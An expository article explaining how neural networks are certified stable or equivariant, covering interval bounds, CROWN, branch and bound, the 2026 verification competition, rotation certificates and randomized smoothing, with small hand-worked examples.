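# Certifying that a neural network's output stays fixed, and why certifying that it changes correctly is harder

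## Networks, properties and certificates

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove what a trained network will do on untested inputs. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the first attempts to the early 2000s, when interest came mostly from avionics. The first programs to check networks automatically appeared around 2010 and could handle networks with some tens of units. Interest revived about a decade after the first attempts, when researchers found that very small changes to an image could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. The field now has standard file formats and a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools.

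Most of this work concerns stability, meaning that the output should stay the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Equivariance instead requires that when the input is transformed, the output changes to match. For example, if a program outputs the name of one of two job applicants, and someone swaps the names on their files, the program should output the other name.

### Scores and margins

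A network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. Verification work mostly uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, write one layer as ReLU(Wz + b), where z is the layer's input list, W the table of weights and b the constants. The last layer omits the ReLU. Training sets W and b, after which the function is fixed.

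Without the ReLUs, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum and there would be little to verify. With them, the formula for the output depends on which units are at zero, and k units allow up to 2^k combinations. ACAS Xu, one of the field's oldest test cases, is a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has only five inputs, five outputs and 300 units, which is tiny by current standards but still allows up to 2^300 combinations.

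A classifier returns one score per class, and its decision is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the highest other score. The decision does not change as long as this margin stays positive.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It chooses between two applicants, Ana and Ben, based only on their years of experience. The input is a pair of numbers (a, b), where a is Ana's years and b is Ben's.

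h₁ = ReLU(a − b)  and  h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

score(Ana) = h₁ + 7  and  score(Ben) = h₂

With seven years for Ana and three for Ben, h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 0. The scores are 11 and 0, so the network picks Ana with a margin of 11. (The constant 7 looks suspicious, and it is.)

### Stability, testing and proof

A decision is stable at an input x, for a radius ε, if every input x′ within distance ε of x gets the same decision. These inputs x′ form the perturbation set. Distance often means the largest change to any single number in the input, which for an image is the largest change to any pixel. For text, the perturbation set can be a finite list of edited versions of x rather than a region around it, such as every version made by replacing certain words with synonyms.

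The literature usually calls this property local robustness, though definitions vary a little. Li and colleagues require the decision to be correct as well as constant. Under the weaker definition, which only requires it to be constant, a proof of robustness around a misclassified image shows that the network gives the same wrong answer for every input the proof covers. For outputs that are not classes, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) use a looser definition in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, which allows f(x) and f(x′) to differ by at most some δ and requires them to be equal when δ is zero.

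"Local" refers to the single starting input x. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses "global robustness" for the same requirement at every input. Global robustness verifiers do not scale to the networks that local verifiers can handle, so people commonly check a sample of inputs one by one and use the result as an estimate for the rest.

The proof for Ana and Ben is short. Let ε be 1, so each number can change by up to a year. Then a lies between 6 and 8, b lies between 2 and 4, and a − b lies between 2 and 6. So h₁ is at least 2 and h₂ is 0. Ana's score is at least 9 and Ben's is 0, so the margin is at least 9 everywhere in the perturbation set. Large networks need more sophisticated methods, but many of those methods also aim to prove a lower bound on the margin that is above zero.

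Testing is much weaker than certification because it checks only some of the x′. For example, each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades. If every pixel may move by up to a tenth of the full range, each has at least 26 permitted values, so there are more than 10^1,100 images around each original. A billion tests that find no change of decision are some evidence that the decision is stable, especially if the search was clever, but they cover almost none of these images. A certificate covers every input in the set, either with a proof or with a statistical guarantee that has a stated probability of error, such as one in a thousand.

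The program that looks for the proof is called a verifier. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) states the verifier's task in its standard form, with a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ on the output. The verifier checks whether Ψ holds for the output of every input that satisfies Φ. For stability, Φ is "x′ lies in the perturbation set" and Ψ is "the decision is the same as at x". The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) returns a proof, a counterexample (an x′ with a different decision), or an inconclusive result.

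A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that soundness rules out missed violations and completeness rules out false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "nothing conclusive" would be sound, though useless.

Both words describe the method in theory, and practice falls somewhat short. Completeness guarantees an answer only given enough time, and real runs have time limits. Ladner and colleagues report a run of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool of 2026, on 60,000 stability questions about six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 2,994 of them, about 5 percent, undecided.

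Verifiers can also be unsound in practice because they are software and have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one, yet eight of the thirteen tools had at least one entry in the organizers' count of errors. α,β-CROWN had one, against 3,164 instances verified, while Agate, an early prototype, had 955. The count combines wrong verdicts with missing counterexamples, so it does not show how many false proofs there were. Debugging cannot entirely remove errors from rounding. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network uses rounded numbers, so a certificate for the mathematical model may not hold for the deployed network very close to a decision boundary. Even with these limits, a certificate is much better evidence than a test.

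### Swapping two names

Defining equivariance requires the concept of a group. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, define a group as a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. The operation must be associative, the set must contain an identity element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Their running example is the four quarter-turns of a square.

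Two applicants give a smaller one. The group has two elements, "do nothing" and "swap the names". Swapping twice is the same as doing nothing, so the swap is its own inverse, and no combination of the two leads outside the set. (With three names, the group of all rearrangements has six elements.)

A group acts on a set when each of its elements transforms the members of that set, "do nothing" leaves every member unchanged, and carrying out two transformations in turn has the same effect as carrying out their combination. Here the group acts on both the files and the answers. The swap turns the file "Ana, seven years; Ben, three years" into "Ben, seven years; Ana, three years", or in the small network (7, 3) into (3, 7). It also turns the answer "Ana" into "Ben" and "Ben" into "Ana". Schuchardt and colleagues point out that one group can act differently on different sets. For example, a rotation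 turns a cloud of points in space but leaves the label "chair" unchanged.

The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group can turn it into. Here, every orbit has two members: the original files and the same files with the names swapped.

Let s be the swap and f the chooser. The chooser is invariant if swapping the names in the files leaves the answer unchanged, f(sx) = f(x), so that Ana wins with seven years and also with three. It is equivariant if swapping the names in the files also swaps the name in the answer, f(sx) = s f(x), so that the answer follows the file, whichever name is on it. For a general group, the same equations must hold for every element g and every input x. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group does nothing to the outputs, as *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems* (2025) observes.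 Older verification papers may use "invariance" differently. Leofante and colleagues use it for any property of the form "if the input satisfies this, the output satisfies that", which has nothing to do with groups.

The small network is not equivariant. When the files are swapped to (3, 7), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 4, so Ana scores 7, Ben scores 4, and Ana gets the job again. This decision is also stable, because with ε at 1 Ben's lead can grow to at most six years, which leaves Ana a margin of at least 1. The network therefore has a valid certificate of stability at both members of the orbit, and it picks Ana at both. The constant 7 gives Ana a head start, so Ben wins only if he is more than seven years ahead. Without it, the two scores would swap whenever a and b do.

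Some language models change their choice between two CVs when the candidates' names are swapped. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to pick the better of two CVs for each of 700 job descriptions. One CV had a woman's name and the other a man's, and he asked again with the names swapped. An equivariant model would pick the same CV both times, and so choose each name once, which would give women exactly half of the choices. They got 56.9 percent, so the models must have picked the woman's name both times in nearly 14 percent of the pairs or more. Most of the models ran with some randomness, so any single reversal may be due to chance, but chance would not favor one sex in every model tested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the percentage may well be different now.

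A more recent audit, *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), tested a different swap on twelve models answering multiple-choice questions about people. Most of them were "decision models", a new class of models that return a choice with probabilities attached, for software to act on without a person in between. Companies already use one of them to score job candidates. The audit exchanged the positions of two answer options without changing their wording, and between 0.0 and 72.6 percent of the choices changed, depending on the model. These changes are faults, because the order of the options should not affect which one is chosen. When the names on two CVs are exchanged, however, a model is at fault if it keeps choosing the same name. Whether an answer should stay the same therefore depends on the transformation and on what the answer refers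 to.

A certificate that a classifier's output stays fixed does not show that the output should stay fixed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this with an MNIST classifier. For 87 percent of the test images, it was proven to give the correct label to the image and to every version of it in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.4 of the full range. They then altered images by hand, within that limit, to try to make people see a different digit. People gave 88 percent of the altered images a new label, and the classifier agreed with them on 12 percent. The proof was valid, but the perturbation set was wide enough to include images of other digits, for which the original label was wrong.

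When names are swapped, the swap and the old answer together determine the new answer, so nobody has to check each example by eye, as somebody did for the altered digits. People usually expect equivariance to be harder to certify than stability, even though knowing how the answer must change would seem to make it convenient to prove. The question is whether it is harder and, if so, where the extra difficulty comes from.

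## Proving stability over a region of inputs

Stability was easy to prove for Ana and Ben because Ana stayed ahead throughout, so neither ReLU switched between zero and a positive value. The next network has one ReLU that does switch, which is enough to show how the main methods differ.

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between two classes, A and B.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  and  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

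score(A) = h₁  and  score(B) = h₂ + 0.75

At the input (1, 1) the scores are 2 and 0.75, so the network picks A with a margin of 1.25. Let each input change by up to 0.5. The perturbation set is then the square in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the margin of A over B is

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75

The lowest value of m on this square is 0.25, so the decision is stable. The cheaper methods cannot prove it, though. (With ten classes there would be nine such margins, one for each competitor of the chosen class, and all nine would have to stay positive.)

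### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network, layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. Applying a ReLU to both ends of its input interval gives the output interval. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

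Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. So h₁ lies between 1 and 3, h₂ lies between 0 and 1, and the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75. A negative bound doesn't prove that the output stays fixed, but this one isn't a counterexample either, because h₁ equals 1 only at (0.5, 0.5) and h₂ equals 1 only at (1.5, 0.5). IBP combines the worst value of each unit even when no single input produces both. These errors build up from layer to layer in a deep network, and the final bounds are usually too wide to be useful unless the network was trained for IBP.

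Smaller regions give tighter intervals. If we cut the square into 25 squares with sides of 0.2 and run IBP on each, the worst lower bound is 0.05, which completes the proof. Splitting suits networks with only a few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. It is infeasible for images, since an MNIST digit has 784 pixels and cutting each pixel's range into five would produce 5^784 boxes.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each unit with straight lines instead of constants, which preserves some of the connection between units that depend on the same inputs. Let z be the sum that enters a ReLU. If z is positive throughout the region, the ReLU returns z, and if z is negative throughout, it returns 0. Only units whose z can have either sign need an approximation.

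Suppose z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises. It lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends, u(z − l)/(u − l), and on or above both 0 and z. These three lines enclose a triangle, so the method is called the triangle relaxation. For h₂, z is x₁ − x₂ and ranges from −1 to 1, so the top edge of the triangle is (z + 1)/2.

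The margin subtracts h₂, so a lower bound on the margin needs an upper bound on h₂. Putting in the top edge gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − 0.75 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.25

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals −0.25. This bound is better than −0.75 but still doesn't prove stability. At that corner the true value of h₂ is 0, while the triangle allows any value up to 0.5, and this gap accounts for the whole error.

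CROWN, a 2018 method that the winner of the 2026 competition builds on, does this for whole networks by working backwards from the margin. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. It then replaces each undecided unit with its upper line if the weight is negative and with a lower line if the weight is positive, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The minimum over a box is then easy to compute by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller.

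The upper line is fixed, but the lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, since all of these lines lie on or below the ReLU. The slope can greatly affect the bound. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) is never negative, but on the same square a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −1, while a slope of 1 gives the exact bound of 0. α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to look for slopes that raise the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any point and keep the best one it has found. Adjusting the slopes doesn't improve the bound on the margin m, which uses only the upper line of h₂, so α-CROWN would also give −0.25.

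### Branch and bound

The remaining error disappears if we treat the two states of h₂ separately. Where x₁ is at least x₂, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.75. Where x₁ is at most x₂, h₂ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75. Both expressions are at least 0.25 on the square, so the decision is stable. The margin equals 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), so this bound is exact.

Branch and bound turns this into a general search. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region and stops if the bound is positive. It also looks for a counterexample, usually with an attack that follows the slope of the margin downhill. If neither succeeds, the verifier picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into two cases by whether the unit's z is positive or negative, and bounds the margin in each. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. Once every unit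 in a case is decided, the margin is a linear function of the inputs and the verifier can find its minimum exactly, so the search is complete.

With k undecided units there are up to 2^k cases, but usually far fewer, because deciding one unit narrows the possible values of others. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs in ACAS Xu networks often decided all the rest.

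Each case has a condition attached, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, and a good verifier uses it to tighten the bounds. Most larger problems need this step, though the example does not. β-CROWN builds these conditions into CROWN's backward pass, which stays fast enough to run many cases at once on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN combines β-CROWN with the adjustable slopes. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), α,β-CROWN's developers describe a further addition that discards parts of a case already known to be safe. They say it more than halved the running time on one type of control problem.

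The number of undecided units depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it has more undecided units but gives the same output for every input. Ladner and colleagues included 120 questions from this tool in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 94. So a verifier can prove a property for one version of a network and fail to prove it for another version that computes the same function.

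### Exact encodings

A general-purpose SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution, can replace a specially written search. Each ReLU in the network becomes the condition "if z ≥ 0 then h = z, otherwise h = 0", and the solver looks for a point in the square where m ≤ 0. In the example, such a point would have to satisfy either 2x₂ ≤ 0.75 or x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.75. Neither is possible when both inputs are at least 0.5, so there is no counterexample and the decision is stable.

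Mixed-integer programming uses a variable b for each undecided ReLU, which must be either 0 or 1, along with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·b,  h ≤ z − l(1 − b)

Setting b to 1 forces h = z, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. A solver that minimizes m under these conditions gets exactly 0.25. If b can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities for h₂ become h ≤ b and h ≤ z + 1 − b. Adding them gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is the top edge of the triangle, and the minimum is again −0.25. Mixed-integer solvers typically start from this fractional version and then split on the values of b, so the exact alternative is also a form of branch and bound.

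Tight bounds l and u help here too. The mixed-integer encoding that Katz and colleagues tested replaces them with a single very large constant, M. In the example, setting M = 100 would let h₂ reach 50 in the fractional version, so the search would start from a lower bound of −49.75 instead of −0.25. α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, but it first computes tight bounds with α-CROWN.

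General-purpose solvers did badly when Katz and colleagues tested them on eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks. Every question had a solution, and each solver had four hours per question. Among the SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, quickly solved the three questions it could handle without splitting and ran out of time on the other five.

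Their own program, Reluplex, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear problems, by allowing a ReLU's input and output values to be temporarily inconsistent, then correcting them. It splits a unit only if five corrections fail to make the values consistent.

Reluplex was still slow on real problems. One property requires, roughly, that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a fixed limit when another aircraft is far away and much slower. ACAS Xu chooses the option with the lowest score. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks, taking about 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions in the competition, including those four, within 116 seconds each. Newer hardware explains some of the difference, but much of it comes from better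 bounds.

### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their problem was to decide whether any input to a network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. In a stability question, such an input is a counterexample. The problem is in the class NP because a proposed input is easy to check by running the network. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all instances of such problems in a reasonable time.

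The proof translates a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the question is whether all the clauses can be true together. Let each input x be 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", so that "not x" is 1 − x. For a clause with statements q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

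Each clause's y value is 1 if at least one of its statements is true and 0 if none is. With n clauses, the y values sum to n exactly when the whole formula is true.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network has to rule these out. The paper's expression, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), doesn't do this. It is supposed to stay between 0 and ε only when x is close to 0 or 1, but it is also zero for every x between ε and 1 − ε. Replacing it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) fixes the problem, because that expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere between them.

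The same construction shows that stability is hard to decide. Adding up the y values and subtracting x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input gives a total that never exceeds n, and equals n only at an assignment that makes the formula true. If a classifier's margin is n minus this total and every input ranges from 0 to 1, its decision is stable exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast and complete verifier for stability could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

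Unless a famous conjecture is false, every complete verifier will be very slow on some networks, though the networks people care about may not be among them. The 2026 competition included 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables each, translated into networks in much this way, and four tools solved all of them. The theorem also doesn't apply to verifiers that may return no answer. IBP and CROWN, for example, always finish quickly but sometimes fail to prove true properties.

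Checking a counterexample is quick because it is a single input, but proving that none exists may require covering an enormous number of cases. This difficulty applies to both stability and equivariance, so NP-completeness alone cannot explain why equivariance would be harder to certify.

### The 2026 competition

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 24 sets of questions, up from 16 the year before, and 3,373 questions in all. A tool gets no points for a question it leaves unanswered. The organizers rescale the points so that the best tool on each set gets 100, which keeps the larger sets from dominating the ranking.

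α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it had no incorrect results.

SuperSimple, a baseline entry, runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. On a set of malware classifiers it proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting was almost unnecessary there. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

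People chose the questions partly for their difficulty, so the 94 percent is not a success rate for networks in general. For two sets of image classifiers, the proposers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, which lowers the overall rate. But nearly a third of all the questions come from safeNLP, a text benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of those questions, and without them its rate would be 91 percent.

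Most of the networks are small. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and in most of the sets no network has more than four million. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million, but there were only 18 questions about it, and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers, which use the same type of architecture as large language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved stability for only 123 of 200 images when each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its full range.

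Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 and won on that set. ACT came tenth overall and had ten incorrect results on other sets, so its perfect score deserves some suspicion. Nobody has refuted the score, but the competition was unlikely to reveal a false proof. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, and they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. For this set, the proposers had removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

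Some benchmark sets exist to catch such errors. One uses 3-SAT formulas with known answers, and SuperSimple got 14 of them wrong. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples deliberately placed where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. The only error by α,β-CROWN was on SoundnessBench, which the tool's own developers had proposed.

Rounding also causes disputes, when one tool proves a property and another finds an input that violates it very slightly. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, because relaxing the conditions can make a true property false.

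In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the perturbation set, and they ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was accepted and any tool that had reported a proof lost points. If the output violated it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, neither the tool that found the counterexample nor the tools that reported a proof lost points. This procedure made the verdicts reproducible, but the organizers' run also rounded its numbers, so verdicts in very close cases still depended partly on convention.

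### Training networks to be certifiable

Certified training makes proofs easier by changing the network. At each training step, the program computes a lower bound on the margin over a region around each training image and adjusts the weights to raise that bound. The resulting networks tend to have tighter bounds but somewhat lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

The competition's "challenging certified training" set uses the six image classifiers from α,β-CROWN's run of 60,000 stability questions. Their training method, MTL-IBP, combines interval bounds with a more ordinary objective, performance on images altered by an attack. CIFAR-10 consists of small color photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 lets every color value change by up to two of its 255 steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for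 which the verifier also proves stability. Ladner and colleagues break down the results of that run by network, with 10,000 images for each:

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
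| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Networks trained to be certifiable are much less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which get more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images right. Networks trained for a radius of 8/255 get fewer than 60 percent right and have certificates for about 35 percent.

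The undecided images can also affect which network looks better. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many undecided images. If all of those were stable, its certified accuracy would be 74.61 percent, against at most 72.62 percent for the narrower network. So the wide network may well be more stable and score lower only because the verifier is too slow.

For the competition, the organizers used ten images per network, including three on which the tool α,β-CROWN had run out of time. It solved 38 of the 60 resulting questions, more than any other tool.

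### Small rotations

So far, each pixel could change independently by a small amount. But even a small rotation can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white. A box wide enough to contain all the rotated images would also contain a huge number of images that no rotation produces, and a network may well misclassify some of those. However, a verifier can use the fact that the rotated images depend on only one number, the angle θ.

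Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG in *Certified geometric robustness*. They developed the method at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA with runway detection in mind. To find a pixel's value after a rotation, the program rotates the pixel's position back into the original image. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. This makes every pixel value a complicated function of the angle θ, with many bends.

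Super-DeepG encloses each of these functions between two straight lines, so that

A·θ + B ≤ pixel value ≤ A′·θ + B′

for every angle in the range. It finds the lower line in three steps, and the upper line in the same way:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a few sample angles and finds the line that stays below all of these values while lying as close to them as possible on average. Between the samples, the true value may still dip below the line.
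2. It computes a limit L on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. It divides the range into many small pieces and measures the gap at the middle of each. Within a piece, the gap can be smaller than this by at most L times half the width of the piece. The program takes the worst result over all pieces and shifts the line by that amount.

Suppose the smallest gap at any midpoint is −0.002, L is 0.1 per degree, and each piece is 0.02 degrees wide. Then the gap is at least −0.002 − 0.1 × 0.01 = −0.003 everywhere, so lowering the line by 0.003 makes it a valid bound for all angles in the range, including those the program didn't test.

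CROWN then treats the lines as an extra first layer of the network, with θ as the only input. This preserves information about how the pixels vary together. For example, if one pixel is 0.5 + θ and another is 0.5 − θ, their sum is always 1. With θ between −0.1 and 0.1, separate intervals for the two pixels would allow any sum from 0.8 to 1.2. Intervals are the special case in which both lines have a slope of zero.

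A straight line fits a curved function well only over a short range, so the program also cuts the range of angles into smaller intervals and verifies each separately. Cohen and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction on 100 MNIST images. They certified 86 of the images with 6-degree intervals and 98 with 1-degree intervals, which is every image that the network classified correctly without rotation.

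Of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network classified 74 correctly without rotation, and Super-DeepG certified 65 for rotations of up to 10 degrees. It took 0.40 seconds per image, while the older method, DeepG, took 211 seconds per image to certify the same number. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor, but making the calculation suitable for graphics processors was a large part of Super-DeepG's contribution.

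*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the single lines with bounds made of several straight pieces, which follow the bends more closely. On the same MNIST task, with intervals of 6 degrees, this method certified 91 percent, compared with 86 percent for Super-DeepG, but took about 28 seconds per image instead of about one. The FGV method instead uses plain intervals over extremely short ranges of angles. It is very fast on networks trained for it, but on the CIFAR-10 network above, which had no such training, it never certified more than 23 percent, however short the ranges became.

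The same approach works for scaling, shearing and shifting an image. Shifts need two parameters, one for each direction, so the number of intervals multiplies. Changes in the position of a real camera are harder still, because nearby objects move across the image more than distant ones. The competition includes 100 such questions, based on detailed scans of rooms, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of them. But the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimeter, or turns about 0.00025 degrees.

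All these certificates prove that a label stays the same while the image changes. Cohen and colleagues plan to extend their method to object detection, where the network must also locate the runway in the image. If the image rotates, the runway's position changes, so the correct output changes too.

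## Statistical certificates from random noise

The methods in the last section work from a network's weights, and most of the networks they can handle are small. Randomized smoothing doesn't use the weights. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of one input, takes a vote among the results, and derives a certificate from the vote counts. The classifier can have any size or design, and query access is enough, so it can even belong to someone else. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) applied the method to a system with more than 850 million parameters, about six times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition. However, the certificate has a small probability of being wrong, and it applies to the result of the vote, not to the original network's output.

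### Why the vote cannot flip

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. Start with any classifier f. Add to each number in the input x an independent random amount from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often on such noisy copies. Let p_A be the probability of that class, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, B. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than

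R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t (not a verifier's input condition), and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. Distance now means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the perturbation set is a ball. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

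The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it. If the input moves a distance d to x′, the cloud moves with it and keeps its shape, so for small d the two clouds mostly overlap. Since f gives a point the same output whichever cloud it came from, the vote cannot change much.

To find out how much, suppose an adversary may design f himself. He must give A 90 percent of the cloud around x, and he wants A to get as little as possible of the cloud around x′. He should therefore give A the points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. How much more common a point is in the first cloud depends only on its position along the line from x to x′, so his best design is a flat cut across that line, with A on the side of x. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other design does better.) For A to hold 90 percent of the first cloud, the cut must lie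 1.28σ beyond x. Measured from x′, it is only 1.28σ − d away, so A keeps at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

of the second cloud. By the same argument, B gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ, and solving for d gives the radius R.

In the example, a move of 0.2 leaves A with at least 68 percent of the votes and B with at most 32 percent. At 0.32, both bounds reach 50 percent. Beyond that distance the adversary's flat cut flips the vote, so p_A and p_B alone cannot certify a larger radius. A real network may well be stable further out, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) obtains larger radii by also using a limit on how quickly the classifier's output can change near x.

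### The price of confidence

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples. In the procedure of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, the program first uses 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely winner. It then uses a fresh batch of up to 100,000 copies to compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most 0.001, and takes one minus this bound as the upper bound on p_B. If the lower bound is not above one half, the program abstains. For example, if the winner gets 900 votes out of 1,000, the lower bound is about 0.87 rather than 0.9, which reduces the radius from 0.32 to about 0.28.

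Unanimous votes don't prove that p_A is 1, either. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so unanimity rules out, at the 0.001 level, only those values of p below 0.001^(1/n). This puts a ceiling on the radius, even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere. With σ = 0.25:

| Unanimous samples | Lower bound on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 |
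| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Certifying a radius of 1 would take about 218,000 samples. Sun and colleagues used 10,000, and their results show the resulting ceiling on the radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.25, a standard smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 35 percent at a radius of 0.75 and exactly zero at 1.

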